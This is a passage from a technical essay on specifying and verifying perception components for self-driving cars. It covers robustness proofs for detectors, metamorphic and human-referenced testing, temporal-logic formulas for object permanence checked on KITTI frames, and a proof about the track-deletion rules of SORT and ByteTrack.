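These changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, noise of 0.0004 is a tenth of one step on the 255-step scale, so a camera that stores whole steps couldn't record it. The brightness proofs allow changes of one or two steps. Cohen and colleagues call the network a toy model and found it least stable when the aircraft was far from the runway. They also considered a second network that would locate the runway's corners inside the box. Published results for such a network certified every case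 only for noise up to 10⁻⁸, compared with 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the box detector. A guarantee for both networks together can't be stronger than the weaker of their separate guarantees.

#### Finding violations as well as proofs

When the method of Cohen and colleagues fails to prove a box stable, it gives no counterexample. *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that can find one, using a rewritten overlap condition. It checks whether I − τU is positive, where I is the intersection, U is the union and τ is the threshold, instead of dividing I by U. Layers added to the detector compute this quantity, so α,β-CROWN can treat it as an ordinary output. The solver first searches for a violation by attacking the network, then tries quick bounds, and splits cases only if neither gives an answer.

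On 680 problems in which a network has to find a handwritten digit in a 90-by-90-pixel image, their method proved 183 safe and found violations in 240, taking 2.7 seconds on average. A version of the method of Cohen and colleagues took about a hundredth of a second and proved 240 safe, but found no violations. The two are worth using together because, if both are sound, they would settle at least 480 of the 680 problems.

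The result also depends on the required overlap. For a traffic-sign detector and changes of at most 0.0001, Elboher and colleagues proved all 100 images robust at an overlap threshold of 0.5, but only 84 at 0.6 and 55 at 0.7. Their runway detector, with 17 million parameters, had an average IoU of 0.52 on undisturbed images, so even a small disturbance could push many boxes below 0.5.

Both groups verified detectors that output one object. In street scenes, which contain many objects, a detector also has to delete duplicate boxes. Elboher and colleagues left this step for later work. The omission matters because a wrong deletion can remove a real pedestrian standing close to another.

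The 2026 competition included a cut-down version of the object detector YOLOv2, run on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The network outputs 845 candidate boxes, and at least one of them must still report the original object with enough confidence. This requirement avoids the clean-up step, but the final list of objects could still be wrong.

### What a proof about pixels leaves out

A network that gives every image the same answer is perfectly robust, so a proof of robustness is useful only alongside evidence of accuracy. If a network takes a pedestrian for a lamp post, a proof of local robustness around that image shows that it will make the same mistake on nearby images. Requiring the network's answers to match the image's label, rather than its original answer, avoids this problem, and the competition's figures for "right and proved robust" use this requirement. But the proof then covers only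 labelled images and their immediate surroundings.

The more serious limitation is that weather, light and movement change pixels by far more than two steps. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 60 and the road behind it 120, on a scale from 0 to 255. If both values halve at dusk, ε would have to be 60 steps to include the dusk image. But an ε of only 30 already permits an image in which coat and road both have a brightness of 90 and the pedestrian can't be seen. No sensible component could satisfy a requirement to report "pedestrian" for that image, so a larger ε can't extend the requirement to cover dusk. Movement causes the same problem, since a turned head or a shift of a single pixel can change the values along an outline by the full contrast between coat and road.

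A requirement can instead describe the change by a physical quantity, such as how far the camera has moved. One set of problems in the competition does this for a classifier of indoor objects. The permitted movements are about 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, far less than a car's camera moves when the car hits a pothole. *COMMIT* (2024) uses a statistical method for detectors that combine several sensors. It divides the range of a change into small intervals, samples the detector's output in each, and computes a lower bound on the IoU of the median box. The bound holds with a chosen confidence, which is weaker than a proof but may be good enough if the range of changes is realistic.

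### Comparing an image with a changed copy

Testers who can do without a proof have more freedom. They can change an image in any way they like and check whether the output changes as it should. This is metamorphic testing, and the rule that links the two outputs is a metamorphic relation. It needs no labels, because the component's answer for the original image serves as the reference for the changed one. These are some relations an engineer might write for a detector:

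| Change to the image | What should happen to the output |
|---|---|
| Mirror it left to right | Every box moves to its mirrored position and keeps its class |
| Rotate it by 3 degrees | The same objects remain, each in a box that fits its new position |
| Make it slightly brighter | Nothing |
| Add light fog | No new objects appear, and nearby ones remain |
| Insert a parked car that hides nothing | One car is added, and the rest stays the same |

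The mirror relation determines exactly where the expected box should be. In an image 1,000 pixels wide, a pedestrian between pixels 200 and 240 must reappear between 760 and 800. The relation for inserted objects is more powerful than the others because the tester knows that the image now contains one more car. A detector that never reports anything passes the other four tests but fails this one. But a pasted car may have odd edges or the wrong shadow, so someone should inspect a failure before attributing it to the detector.

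Each relation also has limits. Mirroring turns a "left turn only" sign into a "right turn only" sign. With enough fog, no camera could show the pedestrian, and the component should not be required to report one. An engineer therefore has to say how much fog, rotation or brightness the requirement covers. An assessor can fairly ask for a better justification than that the number looked reasonable.

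### Measuring how much change people tolerate

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that a change to an image that doesn't affect human performance shouldn't affect the component's performance either. An experiment with people then determines how much change the component must tolerate.

The same increase in brightness can make a car easier to see on a dark street but hide it in a snowfield. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the visible effect of an image change instead of the setting used to make it. Their score, Δ, is one minus visual information fidelity, an existing measure of how much of the original picture's visual information survives. Δ is 0 if people couldn't notice the change or if the change improves the picture, and it approaches 1 as the picture becomes unrecognisable.

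They used a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision to choose eight changes: shifts in the colour channels, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and random noise. For each change, a component has to meet two requirements.

- Correctness-preservation: the component must be right at least as often on changed images with Δ ≤ c as on the originals. Checking this takes labelled images.
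- Prediction-preservation: the component must give the same answer before and after the change at least as often for Δ ≤ p as it does when the change is barely visible. This takes no labels.

The limits c and p are the values of Δ at which people start to do worse. To find them, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to stop further processing in the brain, and the participant then chose "car" or "not car". For each of the eight changes, the experiment used 1,000 pairs of original and changed ImageNet pictures. Five people judged each picture, which gave 80,000 answers, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. Hu and colleagues then sorted the pairs by Δ and looked for the point at which people's results became significantly worse.

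| Change | Limit for correctness (c) | Limit for keeping the same answer (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People tolerated a surprising amount of blur and noise. Contrast differed from the other changes because participants began to change their answers at 0.28, although their accuracy held up until 0.77. Some of the changed answers presumably corrected earlier mistakes, which is a good reason to have both requirements.

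#### The models that failed

Hu and colleagues tested 13 published image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. They suggest this isn't surprising, since nobody had trained the models on the full range of changes that people tolerate.

The result for the ImageNet models is weaker than it sounds. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, was right on 99.53 per cent of original pictures and 99.08 per cent of noisy ones, a drop of 0.45 percentage points. The standard deviation of that estimate was 0.61 points. To pass with 95 per cent confidence, the model would have had to do about 1.0 point better on noisy pictures than on clean ones. Even a perfect score on the noisy pictures would have been only 0.47 points better, so the model could not have passed. A larger test sample or a small permitted drop would make the requirement usable.

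Some of the CIFAR-10 results are much more convincing. One model's accuracy fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent when the contrast changed within the range that people tolerate. It also kept only 88.8 per cent of its answers, when the requirement was 99.1. Models can rank differently on the two requirements. For JPEG compression, one model came second of seven at staying correct and last at keeping its answers.

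Hu and colleagues compared their tests with ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, two standard collections of artificially damaged pictures with five preset strengths for each kind of damage. For some kinds, the strengths stop well short of what people can handle, and for others they go beyond it. A good score on these collections therefore doesn't show that a model can handle all the damage a person can.

The human reference only sets the range of image changes that the requirement covers. A classifier that always answers "car" still passes in principle, because its answer never changes and, if the mix of classes stays the same, neither does its accuracy. An engineer therefore has to add a minimum accuracy on the original images.

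### Human error and laboratory viewing

For correctness-preservation, the labels define what is right, and the experiment only measures how much image damage people can cope with. The proposal therefore doesn't assume that people are right, which matters because they overlook pedestrians, especially at night. If people can't see a pedestrian in a dark coat, the requirement doesn't apply to that image. That is acceptable for a minimum requirement on a camera, as long as nobody treats it as the whole specification. A car with lidar should still detect that pedestrian, at a distance determined by braking rather than human sight.

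The limits depend partly on how many answers the experiment collected. Hu and colleagues looked for a statistically significant drop in human performance, and a small experiment can detect only a large drop. If people are normally right 99 per cent of the time, it would take six errors in 250 answers (2.4 per cent) at a given level of frost to show a significant drop. With only 50 answers, it would take three errors (6 per cent). Less data therefore puts the limit further beyond the point where human performance starts to fall. This makes the requirement stricter, which is safer, but a supplier could fairly complain that it no longer reflects what a human can see.

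A more serious objection is that laboratory conditions differ from driving. Participants saw a still picture for a fifth of a second and knew that they were looking for a car. A driver can watch an object for several seconds, but may be tired, dazzled or looking at the radio. Hu and colleagues kept the viewing time short to make the comparison with a machine fair, but this probably makes the limits too lenient for a safety requirement, since a driver who looked for longer could cope with more frost or blur. Attentive participants set a higher standard than distracted drivers would, which is no reason to relax it.

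The limits also apply only to the kind of image used in the experiment. For frost, the correctness limit was 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on the much coarser CIFAR-10 pictures. Neither number is valid for pedestrians seen through a windscreen, and Hu and colleagues say that each new combination of task, images and changes needs its own experiment. Such an experiment takes little viewing time, about 1,000 seconds in total for the 5,000 answers on changed pictures for one type of change. Within one collection, the results seem stable, since random subsets with 60 per cent of the pictures gave much the same curves.

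A single Δ for the whole picture may also miss a small but dangerous change. A patch of frost that covers only a distant child hides the child completely but barely lowers the fidelity of the picture. An engineer could instead measure the change inside each object's box, but would then need boxes for the test images. Even so, a driver who sees the child disappear behind the frost knows that the child is still there, and a requirement on single images can't cover this ability in a perception component because it depends on having seen the child earlier.

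## Writing object permanence as a formal requirement

Physical objects do not vanish. If a perception component reports an object in the road 20 metres ahead and reports nothing there one frame later, either something has hidden the object or at least one of the two outputs is wrong. This is true whether the object was a pedestrian, a cyclist or a litter bin, so an engineer can check for such disappearances without labels and without defining any of these classes. The check can't determine whether the component missed a real object in the second frame or reported a nonexistent one in the first.

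Fulton and colleagues put object permanence first on their list of properties to verify, but they did not write it as a formula. To write one, an engineer has to decide when two detections belong to the same object and which reasons for a disappearance are acceptable. The formula could also go into a contract between a carmaker and a supplier. Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, point out that carmakers and their suppliers have no clear, formal way to exchange requirements on perception.

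### A temporal logic for lists of objects

Ordinary temporal logics describe a fixed set of signals, such as a car's speed and its distance from the kerb, so they can't easily describe a list that has three objects in one frame and five in the next. In 2018, Adel Dokhanchi and three colleagues introduced Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), the first temporal logic designed for the output of object detectors. Arizona State University's patent document *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles* gives its full grammar. TQTL can refer to "every object in this frame" or "some object in this frame". It can also freeze a frame, which means storing it so that a later part of the formula can refer to it.

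Hekmatnejad and colleagues added operators for comparing boxes. They called the larger language Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), and its journal version appeared as *Formalizing and evaluating requirements of perception systems* (2024). These are the symbols needed here, slightly simplified:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □φ | φ is true in this frame and every later one |
| ○φ | φ is true in the next frame |
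| ⊙φ | φ was true in the previous frame |
| ∀a@x | for every object a in this frame, which is stored as x |
| ∃b | for at least one object b in this frame |
| b = a | b has the same identifier as a |
| τ − x and F − x | the seconds and the frames that have passed since x |
| C(a) and P(a) | the class and the confidence of a |
| σ(a) ⊓ σ(b) | the region shared by the boxes of a and b |

The simplest version of object permanence is then

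□ ∀a@x. ○ ∃b. (b = a).

To check this requirement, a program takes each frame in turn and looks for every object's identifier in the next frame. The last frame has no successor and the first has no predecessor, so the formulas below use "weak" forms of ○ and ⊙, which count as true at the last and first frames respectively.

TQTL also gives each formula a score, which is positive if the data satisfy it. If the confidence must be above 0.6 and the detector reports 0.57, the natural score is −0.03. A formula about "some object" takes the highest score among the objects, and one about "every object" takes the lowest, so a single object with a negative score makes an "every object" requirement fail.

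### Six frames of a street scene

Hekmatnejad and colleagues try out their formulas on six frames from the KITTI street recordings, processed by a detector based on the SqueezeDet network. The frames are 0.04 seconds apart. Each row of the table below follows one place in the image, and each cell gives the identifier, class and confidence of the box found there.

| Place | Frame 0 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
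|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 car 0.88 | 1 car 0.88 | 1 car 0.89 | 1 car 0.92 | 1 car 0.91 | 1 car 0.92 |
| Centre, wide box | 2 cyclist 0.75 | 2 cyclist 0.57 | 2 pedestrian 0.65 | 2 cyclist 0.59 | none | 2 cyclist 0.62 |
| Centre, narrow box | 3 pedestrian 0.63 | none | none | 3 pedestrian 0.72 | 2 pedestrian 0.80 | 3 pedestrian 0.68 |
| Right | 4 pedestrian 0.64 | 3 pedestrian 0.64 | 3 pedestrian 0.64 | 5 pedestrian 0.76 | none | none |
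| Right, second box | none | none | none | 4 car 0.58 | none | none |

The narrow box lies inside the wide one whenever both are present, so the detector may be reporting one rider twice. The researchers assigned the identifiers by hand and note that some are wrong. The example therefore shows how the formulas behave but is not evidence about any real tracker.

### A new object still exists in the next frames

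Hekmatnejad and colleagues require each object to exist in the next two frames, if those frames come within a second. In symbols:

□ ∀a@x. ( New(a) ⇒ □( (F − x ≤ 2 ∧ τ − x ≤ 1) ⇒ ∃b. (b = a) ) )

New(a) is short for ⊙∀c. (c ≠ a), meaning that no object in the previous frame had a's identifier. Everything in frame 0 counts as new. Identifier 4 is missing from frame 1, so the six frames violate the requirement.

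The person on the right is still detected in frame 1, but under a new identifier. In frame 0, the box of object 4 runs from 861 to 954 pixels across and from 133 to 329 down. In frame 1, a box with identifier 3 runs from 877 to 972 across and from 136 to 330 down. The two boxes share 77 × 193 = 14,861 pixels and together cover 21,797, so their intersection over union is 0.68. Changing a person's identifier is a smaller error than losing the person, but it still matters because a tracker that starts a new track has to estimate the person's velocity from scratch.

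### The class stays the same

Once an object has a class, it should keep it:

□ ∀a@x. □ ∀b. ( (b = a ∧ C(a) > 0) ⇒ C(b) = C(a) )

Class 0 stands for "not yet classified". Object 2 violates this requirement when its class changes from cyclist to pedestrian in frame 2. Its boxes in frames 1 and 2 have an intersection over union of 0.76, so they almost certainly show the same object. One frame later, its class changes back to cyclist. A cyclist can become a pedestrian by getting off the bicycle, but can't get off and back on within 80 milliseconds.

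A requirement can also allow for some confusion between classes. In an example from Fainekos and colleagues, any cyclist reported with a confidence above 0.7 must still be a cyclist, with a confidence above 0.6, in each of the next five frames:

□ ∀a@x. ( (C(a) = cyclist ∧ P(a) > 0.7) ⇒ □( F − x ≤ 5 ⇒ ∃b. (b = a ∧ C(b) = cyclist ∧ P(b) > 0.6) ) )

SqueezeDet violated this requirement on a KITTI recording because it reported no cyclist in frames 84 and 85. A relaxed requirement accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist had been. The version from Arizona State University also requires the pedestrian's confidence to be above 0.6. The recording satisfies this relaxed formula, so the detector still detected the object but changed its class from cyclist to pedestrian.

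The same relaxed requirement narrowly fails on the six frames above. Object 2 starts as a cyclist with a confidence of 0.75. In frames 2 to 4 there is a sufficiently confident pedestrian within 40 pixels, and in frame 5 the object is classified as a cyclist again, with a confidence of 0.62. Only frame 1 fails, with a score of −0.03, even though the class hadn't changed. The score is useful here because it distinguishes a narrow failure from a cyclist who has disappeared.

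### The box overlaps its earlier box

If an identifier stays with the same object, the box should move only a little between frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues require a car's box to overlap its first box in each of the next three frames, by at least 10 per cent of its area:

□ ∀a@x. ( New(a) ⇒ □( 1 ≤ F − x ≤ 3 ⇒ ∀b. ( b = a ⇒ Area(σ(a) ⊓ σ(b)) ≥ 0.1 × Area(σ(b)) ) ) )

This requirement is meant to check that the camera's frame rate is high enough, but it also catches identifiers that jump from one object to another. Between frames 0 and 1, identifier 3 jumps from the narrow box in the centre to the person on the right, about 350 pixels away. The existence requirement doesn't catch this because identifier 3 is still on the list.

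An engineer can learn more by checking identifiers and boxes together. All four combinations occur in the six frames:

| Same identifier in the next frame | Overlapping box of the same class | What probably happened | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The object was tracked | Object 1, throughout |
| No | Yes | It was renamed | Object 4 after frame 0 |
| Yes | No | Its identifier went to another object | Object 3 after frame 0 |
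| No | No | It was lost | Object 5 after frame 3 |

This also makes the requirements less dependent on the tracker. Researchers at Arizona State University call it a necessary assumption that each object has one identifier throughout the video, but a faulty tracker breaks this assumption. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest checking that two boxes overlap and have the same class instead of comparing identifiers. This check needs a high frame rate. If the component processed only every third frame, the person on the right would move far enough between processed frames to reduce the intersection over union from 0.68 to 0.11.

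### A disappearance has an occluder

An object can leave the image at its border, or something can move in front of it. If a confident detection disappears away from the border, another object should therefore be close enough to have hidden it:

□ ∀a@x. ( (P(a) > p ∧ Inside(a) ∧ ○∀b. (b ≠ a)) ⇒ ∃c. ( c ≠ a ∧ Area(σ(a) ⊓ σ(c)) > 0 ) )

Inside(a) means that a's box is farther than a chosen margin from every border, and p is a chosen confidence. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also accept an occluder if its box and a's overlap only across frames, with one box taken from the current frame and the other from the next.

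Developmental psychologists have studied a similar condition in people. Bremner (2012) discusses what young infants need to see to perceive that an object persists when it goes out of sight, and whether its gradual disappearance is enough without a visible occluder.

Overlapping boxes are weak evidence that one object hid the other. If the detector loses a pedestrian standing in front of a parked car, the car counts as her occluder if overlap is the only test, even though it is behind her. On a flat road, an engineer can also require the occluder's box to reach lower in the image than the hidden object's box, which normally means the occluder is nearer to the camera.

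In frame 3, the box for the pedestrian on the right overlaps a box labelled "car", and both are gone in frame 4. If both detections had high enough confidence and were far enough from the border, each would count as the other's occluder, and the formula would allow both to disappear unexplained. The formula should therefore also require the occluder to be present in the next frame.

There will also be false alarms. A detector that reports only cars, cyclists and pedestrians doesn't report hedges or walls, so a person who walks behind a hedge seems to vanish for no reason. A map or a lidar scan could supply the missing occluders.

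### A reappearance is on the side where the object left

An object that leaves the image on the right shouldn't come back on the left a moment later. The formula from Hekmatnejad and colleagues covers the second after an exit on the right, and can be written like this:

□ ∀a@x. ○∀b@y. ( ExitRight(a, b) ⇒ ○□( (τ − y < 1 ∧ ∀c. (c ≠ a)) ⇒ ○∀d. ( d = a ⇒ Left(d) > ¾W ) ) )

Here W is the width of the image and Left(d) is the left edge of d's box. ExitRight(a, b) means that b shows the same object as a, one frame later, that the object has moved to the right, that b's left edge is in the right-hand quarter of the image, and that the object is missing from the next frame. If the object returns within a second, it must return in the same quarter. The engineer needs a mirrored formula for exits on the left.

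The six frames satisfy this requirement without ever triggering it. Identifier 3 is on the right in frame 2, missing in frame 4 and in the centre in frame 5, but it doesn't count as having left on the right because it had already jumped back to the centre in frame 3. The person who really was on the right in frame 3 had just received identifier 5, so the formula has no earlier box with that identifier to show that he was moving right. With correct identifiers, the requirement would have applied to him, and the frames would still have satisfied it because he doesn't reappear.

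The rule applies to image borders. A cyclist who rides behind a van normally comes out on the other side, so a requirement for occluded objects has to use the tracker's predicted position.

### Requirements that pass because there was nothing to check

A detector that never reports anything satisfies all five requirements. "Every object still exists in the next frame" is true if the detector reports no objects. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

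It can also occur when the list is full. Hekmatnejad and colleagues report that the six frames satisfy the occluder requirement, but only because every object was too close to a border for the requirement to apply. The pass therefore doesn't show that the component handles occlusion correctly.

Confidence thresholds can even make a requirement easier for a worse detector to pass. Another requirement in the same paper applies to pedestrians with a confidence above 0.8. For the next second, such a pedestrian must keep a confidence above 0.7, stay classified as a pedestrian and not overlap any other box. The six frames satisfy this because the highest confidence of any pedestrian is exactly 0.80, for object 2 in frame 4. If the detector had reported 0.81, the requirement would have applied and failed, since the detector classifies object 2 as a cyclist in frame 5. A supplier could therefore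 pass by lowering the detector's confidence in every object.

The remedy is to count how often the condition before the arrow was true, as in "no violations in 40,000 disappearances away from the border". Without that count, "no violations" may mean that there was nothing to check. An engineer also needs to require a minimum recall on labelled data, to catch a detector that misses pedestrians altogether.

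### Formulas that differ from their sentences

The existence requirement is that each object will exist in the next two frames, but New(a) restricts its formula to objects that have just appeared. A tracker could therefore follow a pedestrian for ten seconds and then lose her permanently without violating the formula. In the six frames, identifier 3 is present for four frames and missing from the fifth, which isn't a violation either. Deleting New(a) would fix this, but then any car that drove out of the picture would cause a violation. An engineer can instead add the occluder requirement, which applies to both old and new objects.

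A formula can also be stricter than the sentence it formalizes. Hekmatnejad and colleagues want each new object to receive a class within a second and keep it "until it disappears". For an object that starts without a class, however, their formula requires a classified object with that identifier in every later frame of the recording. A car that is classified in time and then drives away therefore violates the formula, even though it satisfies the sentence. Their overlap formula is too broad because it never mentions class, although the sentence is about cars. They report that the six frames satisfy this formula. The car on the left does satisfy it, but the frames violate the formula as printed because of identifier 3.

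The most instructive slip is in Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*. They require each object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by more than 30 per cent. The core of their formula is

∃b. ( b = a ⇒ the boxes of a and b overlap ).

An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so "∃b. (b = a ⇒ overlap)" is satisfied if the previous frame contained any object other than a, such as a parked car. Taking that object as b makes b = a false, and the requirement holds wherever a's box has gone. The engineer has to choose between two sensible alternatives. "∃b. (b = a ∧ overlap)" requires a to have existed in the previous frame and overlapped, while "∀b. (b = a ⇒ overlap)" requires overlap only if a existed.

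Testing the formula on short, handwritten lists of objects can catch mistakes that reading it misses. Some lists should each contain one deliberate error, and the formula should fail on them. Two frames with a parked car and a pedestrian whose box jumps across the image would have exposed the problem quickly. Lists without errors are just as necessary, to check that the formula holds when, for instance, a car drives out of the picture.

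### Trackers that never delete anything

A tracker that never deletes an object satisfies a requirement that objects persist. But it would soon report many objects that aren't there, and the car would brake for people who had walked away or never existed. The specification therefore also needs requirements that limit what the tracker may report.

One of them applies to new objects the principle that object permanence applies to old ones. Objects don't come from nowhere, so a confident object far from the border should have been there one frame earlier:

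□ ∀a@x. ( (P(a) > 0.8 ∧ Inside(a)) ⇒ ⊙∃b. (b = a ∧ P(b) > 0.7) )

Balakrishnan and colleagues wrote this requirement to find detectors that keep losing and regaining objects, but it also catches a phantom object that suddenly appears in the middle of the road. It needs an exception for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, and it misses a phantom whose confidence rises gradually, from 0.6 to 0.75 to 0.85. Hekmatnejad and colleagues similarly require that any car driving towards the vehicle was also present, and farther away, in the previous frame. In their example, a nearby car violates this requirement because the detector missed it in the earlier lidar frame, although the new detection is correct.

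A phantom that has been on the list for a while passes both of these requirements. To catch it, the engineer has to compare the track with sensor data. Hekmatnejad and colleagues propose that a car detected by lidar must have some laser returns inside its box unless something hides it. Their formula covers a specific situation on the left of the vehicle, but the general idea is

□ ∀a. ( InView(a) ⇒ ¬Empty(a) ),

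where InView(a) means that nothing blocks the line from the sensor to a, and Empty(a) means that a's box contains no laser returns. An empty box in plain view is probably a phantom, while an empty box behind another car may be a correct memory of a car that is still there. Very dark surfaces sometimes return no laser light, so it would be unwise to delete a track after a single empty frame.

### How long to remember a hidden object

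The occluder requirement allows the component to drop a pedestrian as soon as a van hides her. That is reasonable for a detector, which reports only what is visible in one frame, but a tracker should keep tracking her. Fainekos and colleagues leave open how long it should do so.

Whatever the answer, a requirement for the tracker can use the operator U ("until"), with T as the time limit:

□ ∀a@x. ( Seen(a) ⇒ ( ∃b. (b = a) U ( Gone(a) ∨ τ − x > T ) ) )

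Once the sensors have seen an object, its track must stay on the list until the object is known to be gone or T seconds have passed. Gone(a) is true if the object has left the sensors' field of view, or if its predicted position is in plain view and has been empty for several frames. If the recording ends before either happens, the requirement counts as satisfied.

Seen(a) means that a measurement in the current frame supports the track. Without this condition, the formula would apply to a hidden pedestrian in every frame, because she remains on the list, and would restart the clock each time. The tracker could then never delete her for having been hidden too long. The tracker has to mark which positions it measured and which it only predicted so that Seen(a) can be checked.

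T is in seconds rather than frames because 50 frames span two seconds only if the camera drops none. Yu and Waga, in *Timed Perception Pattern Matching using Spatial Timed Automata*, likewise search perception data for exact durations, such as a pedestrian staying within 3 metres of the car for at least half a second.

Suppose a pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s behind a van 5 metres long. She reappears after 3.3 seconds, so a tracker that deletes unseen objects after T = 2 seconds loses her shortly before she comes back into view, when she matters most. Setting T to 4 seconds is enough if she keeps walking. But after 4 seconds she could be up to 6 metres from where she disappeared, in either direction, and a child running at 3 m/s could be 12 metres away. If she stops behind the van to wait for a gap in the traffic, no fixed T is certain to be long enough.

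For a moving car, the limit is probably better tied to a place than to a time. The tracker would keep the pedestrian until the car has passed the van or its sensors show that nobody is behind the van. The car would then sometimes slow down for someone who has gone into a shop, which would delay it by a few seconds. This works less well in a traffic jam on a shopping street, where the car may stand still while dozens of people walk behind vans and never come back into view. There the tracker also needs a time limit, which should be generous for anyone who could step directly into the car's path.

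None of this applies to a pedestrian who stays in plain view. For her, braking distance sets the longest tolerable gap.

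## Proving persistence by separating the tracker from the detector

A pedestrian in plain view can drop off the object list because the detector missed her or because the tracker deleted her track. Nobody can yet prove when a detector with millions of parameters will miss someone. But many trackers are ordinary programs of a few hundred lines, and their rule for deleting tracks is simple enough to prove correct on paper. If the tracker provably keeps a track through k missed frames, the engineer can require only that the detector never miss a visible pedestrian more than k frames in a row.

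### The deletion rule in two common trackers

Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, introduced SORT, on which many later trackers build. In each frame, SORT does the following:

1. It predicts where each tracked box should be now, assuming constant velocity. For this it uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines predictions with measurements according to how uncertain each is.
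2. It computes the intersection over union (IoU) of every predicted box with every detection, and chooses the pairing with the best total overlap. It rejects pairs that overlap too little.
3. It corrects each matched track using its detection. An unmatched track keeps its predicted position, and its count of consecutive misses goes up by one.
4. It deletes tracks whose count has reached a limit. Unmatched detections start new tracks, which must collect further matches before the tracker confirms them.

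Bewley and colleagues set the limit to one frame, so a single missed detection deletes the track. They considered the constant-velocity prediction too poor to rely on for longer, and they were not trying to recognise objects that return. An object that reappears gets a new identifier, so SORT has no object permanence with these settings.

*ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) keeps an unmatched track for 30 frames, or 1.2 seconds at 25 frames a second. To find more matches, it first compares the tracks with detections above 0.6 confidence, then compares the leftover tracks with the less confident detections. This helps when a half-hidden person's confidence score falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which many trackers would treat as a miss. On validation data from MOT17, a standard collection of pedestrian videos, ByteTrack made 159 identity switches, compared with 291 for SORT.

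### The proof

Let m be a track's count of consecutive misses, and suppose the tracker deletes a confirmed track only if m is greater than k. Then it deletes a confirmed track only after k + 1 consecutive unmatched frames.

The proof uses the fact that m always equals the number of frames since the track's last match. This is true immediately after a match, when both are zero. If it is true after one frame, it is also true after the next, because an unmatched frame adds one to both numbers and a match resets both to zero. When the tracker deletes the track, m is at least k + 1, so the last k + 1 frames were all unmatched. Therefore, a track with at least one match in every k + 1 consecutive frames is never deleted.

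The proof holds for any video and any detector, but it makes some assumptions about the program:

- No other part of the code deletes confirmed tracks. Code that removes duplicate tracks, or restarts the tracker after a fault, needs its own proof.
- Every frame reaches the tracker once and in order. If the camera drops frames, the gap grows in seconds but m doesn't increase.
- The engineer has read the limit correctly. The version of SORT in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* deletes a track when its count reaches the limit, whereas *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017) deletes it when the count exceeds the limit. With a limit of 5, a track survives four misses in one tracker and five in the other.

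The proof must also cover the program that runs in the car. Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode deletes unmatched tracks immediately, and the 30 frames appear only in the accompanying text. Nobody seems to have published a machine-checked proof of either tracker, although the deletion rule seems easily verifiable with tools such as CBMC, which Hsieh and colleagues used on a vehicle's controller.

ByteTrack keeps unmatched tracks in memory but leaves them out of its output, so a planner that reads this output loses the pedestrian at the first missed detection. To satisfy the persistence requirement, the component has to output these tracks too, marked as predictions.

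### When a detection fails to match

The proof is about unmatched frames, and a frame can be unmatched even if the detector found the pedestrian. To turn the theorem into a requirement on the detector, the engineer must also assume that the tracker matches every detection of the pedestrian to the pedestrian's track.

This assumption can fail if the prediction is too far off. ByteTrack rejects a match if the IoU is below 0.2, so if a pedestrian's box is 50 pixels wide and the prediction is off only horizontally, the match fails once the error exceeds 33 pixels. A pothole could jolt the camera enough to cause this. The tracker may also assign one person's detection to another person's track when the two cross. *ByteTraX* (2026) reports that ByteTrack often breaks tracks and reassigns identifiers when detection confidence fluctuates, because its default configuration uses confidence to score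 possible matches.

A wrong match also resets the count to zero, so a track can persist by following a different person or a series of false detections. The theorem guarantees that the tracker keeps the track, but the track may no longer describe the same pedestrian.

If the matching assumption holds, we only need to show that the detector never misses the pedestrian in more than k consecutive frames. This is a weak requirement. With k = 5, a detector that finds the pedestrian in only every sixth frame meets it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest relaxing a strict classification requirement to four correct frames out of five. Applied to detection in every five consecutive frames, that rule would forbid even two misses in a row.

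### How often a detector misses six times in a row

Suppose k = 5 and the detector misses a visible pedestrian in 5 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of six in a row starting at a given frame is 0.05⁶, or about 0.000000016. At 25 frames a second, the tracker would lose a pedestrian who stayed permanently in view about once a month.

Suppose instead that a miss follows a miss 80 per cent of the time, while the overall miss rate is still 5 per cent. The probability of six misses in a row rises to 0.05 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.016, which is a million times higher. A gap starts in 1 per cent of frames, and a third of the gaps last at least six frames, so the tracker would lose the same pedestrian about every 12 seconds.

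Measuring this correlation requires video with every frame labelled. For each visible pedestrian, an engineer marks each frame as a hit or a miss, then calculates the share of misses that are followed by another miss. If misses were independent, that share would be 5 per cent in this example.

That share alone isn't enough to estimate how often long runs of misses occur. A detector could miss 4 per cent of pedestrians throughout a long stretch of video, and miss the others at random in about one frame in 100. As in the simple model above, its overall miss rate would be 5 per cent and a miss would follow a miss 80 per cent of the time. But the probability of 31 misses in a row would be 0.04, compared with 0.00006 in the simple model. Mao and colleagues found that real detectors do have such "hard instances". The engineer should therefore count the runs of each length directly, separately for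 conditions such as darkness and distance.

The tracker's own log takes less work to use because it can record each track's count of misses. However, it shows the full length of a gap only if the track is later matched to a detection. If the tracker deletes the track, the log doesn't show whether the pedestrian was still there. The log is therefore least informative about the longest gaps, which matter most.

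### Why a surviving track may be in the wrong place

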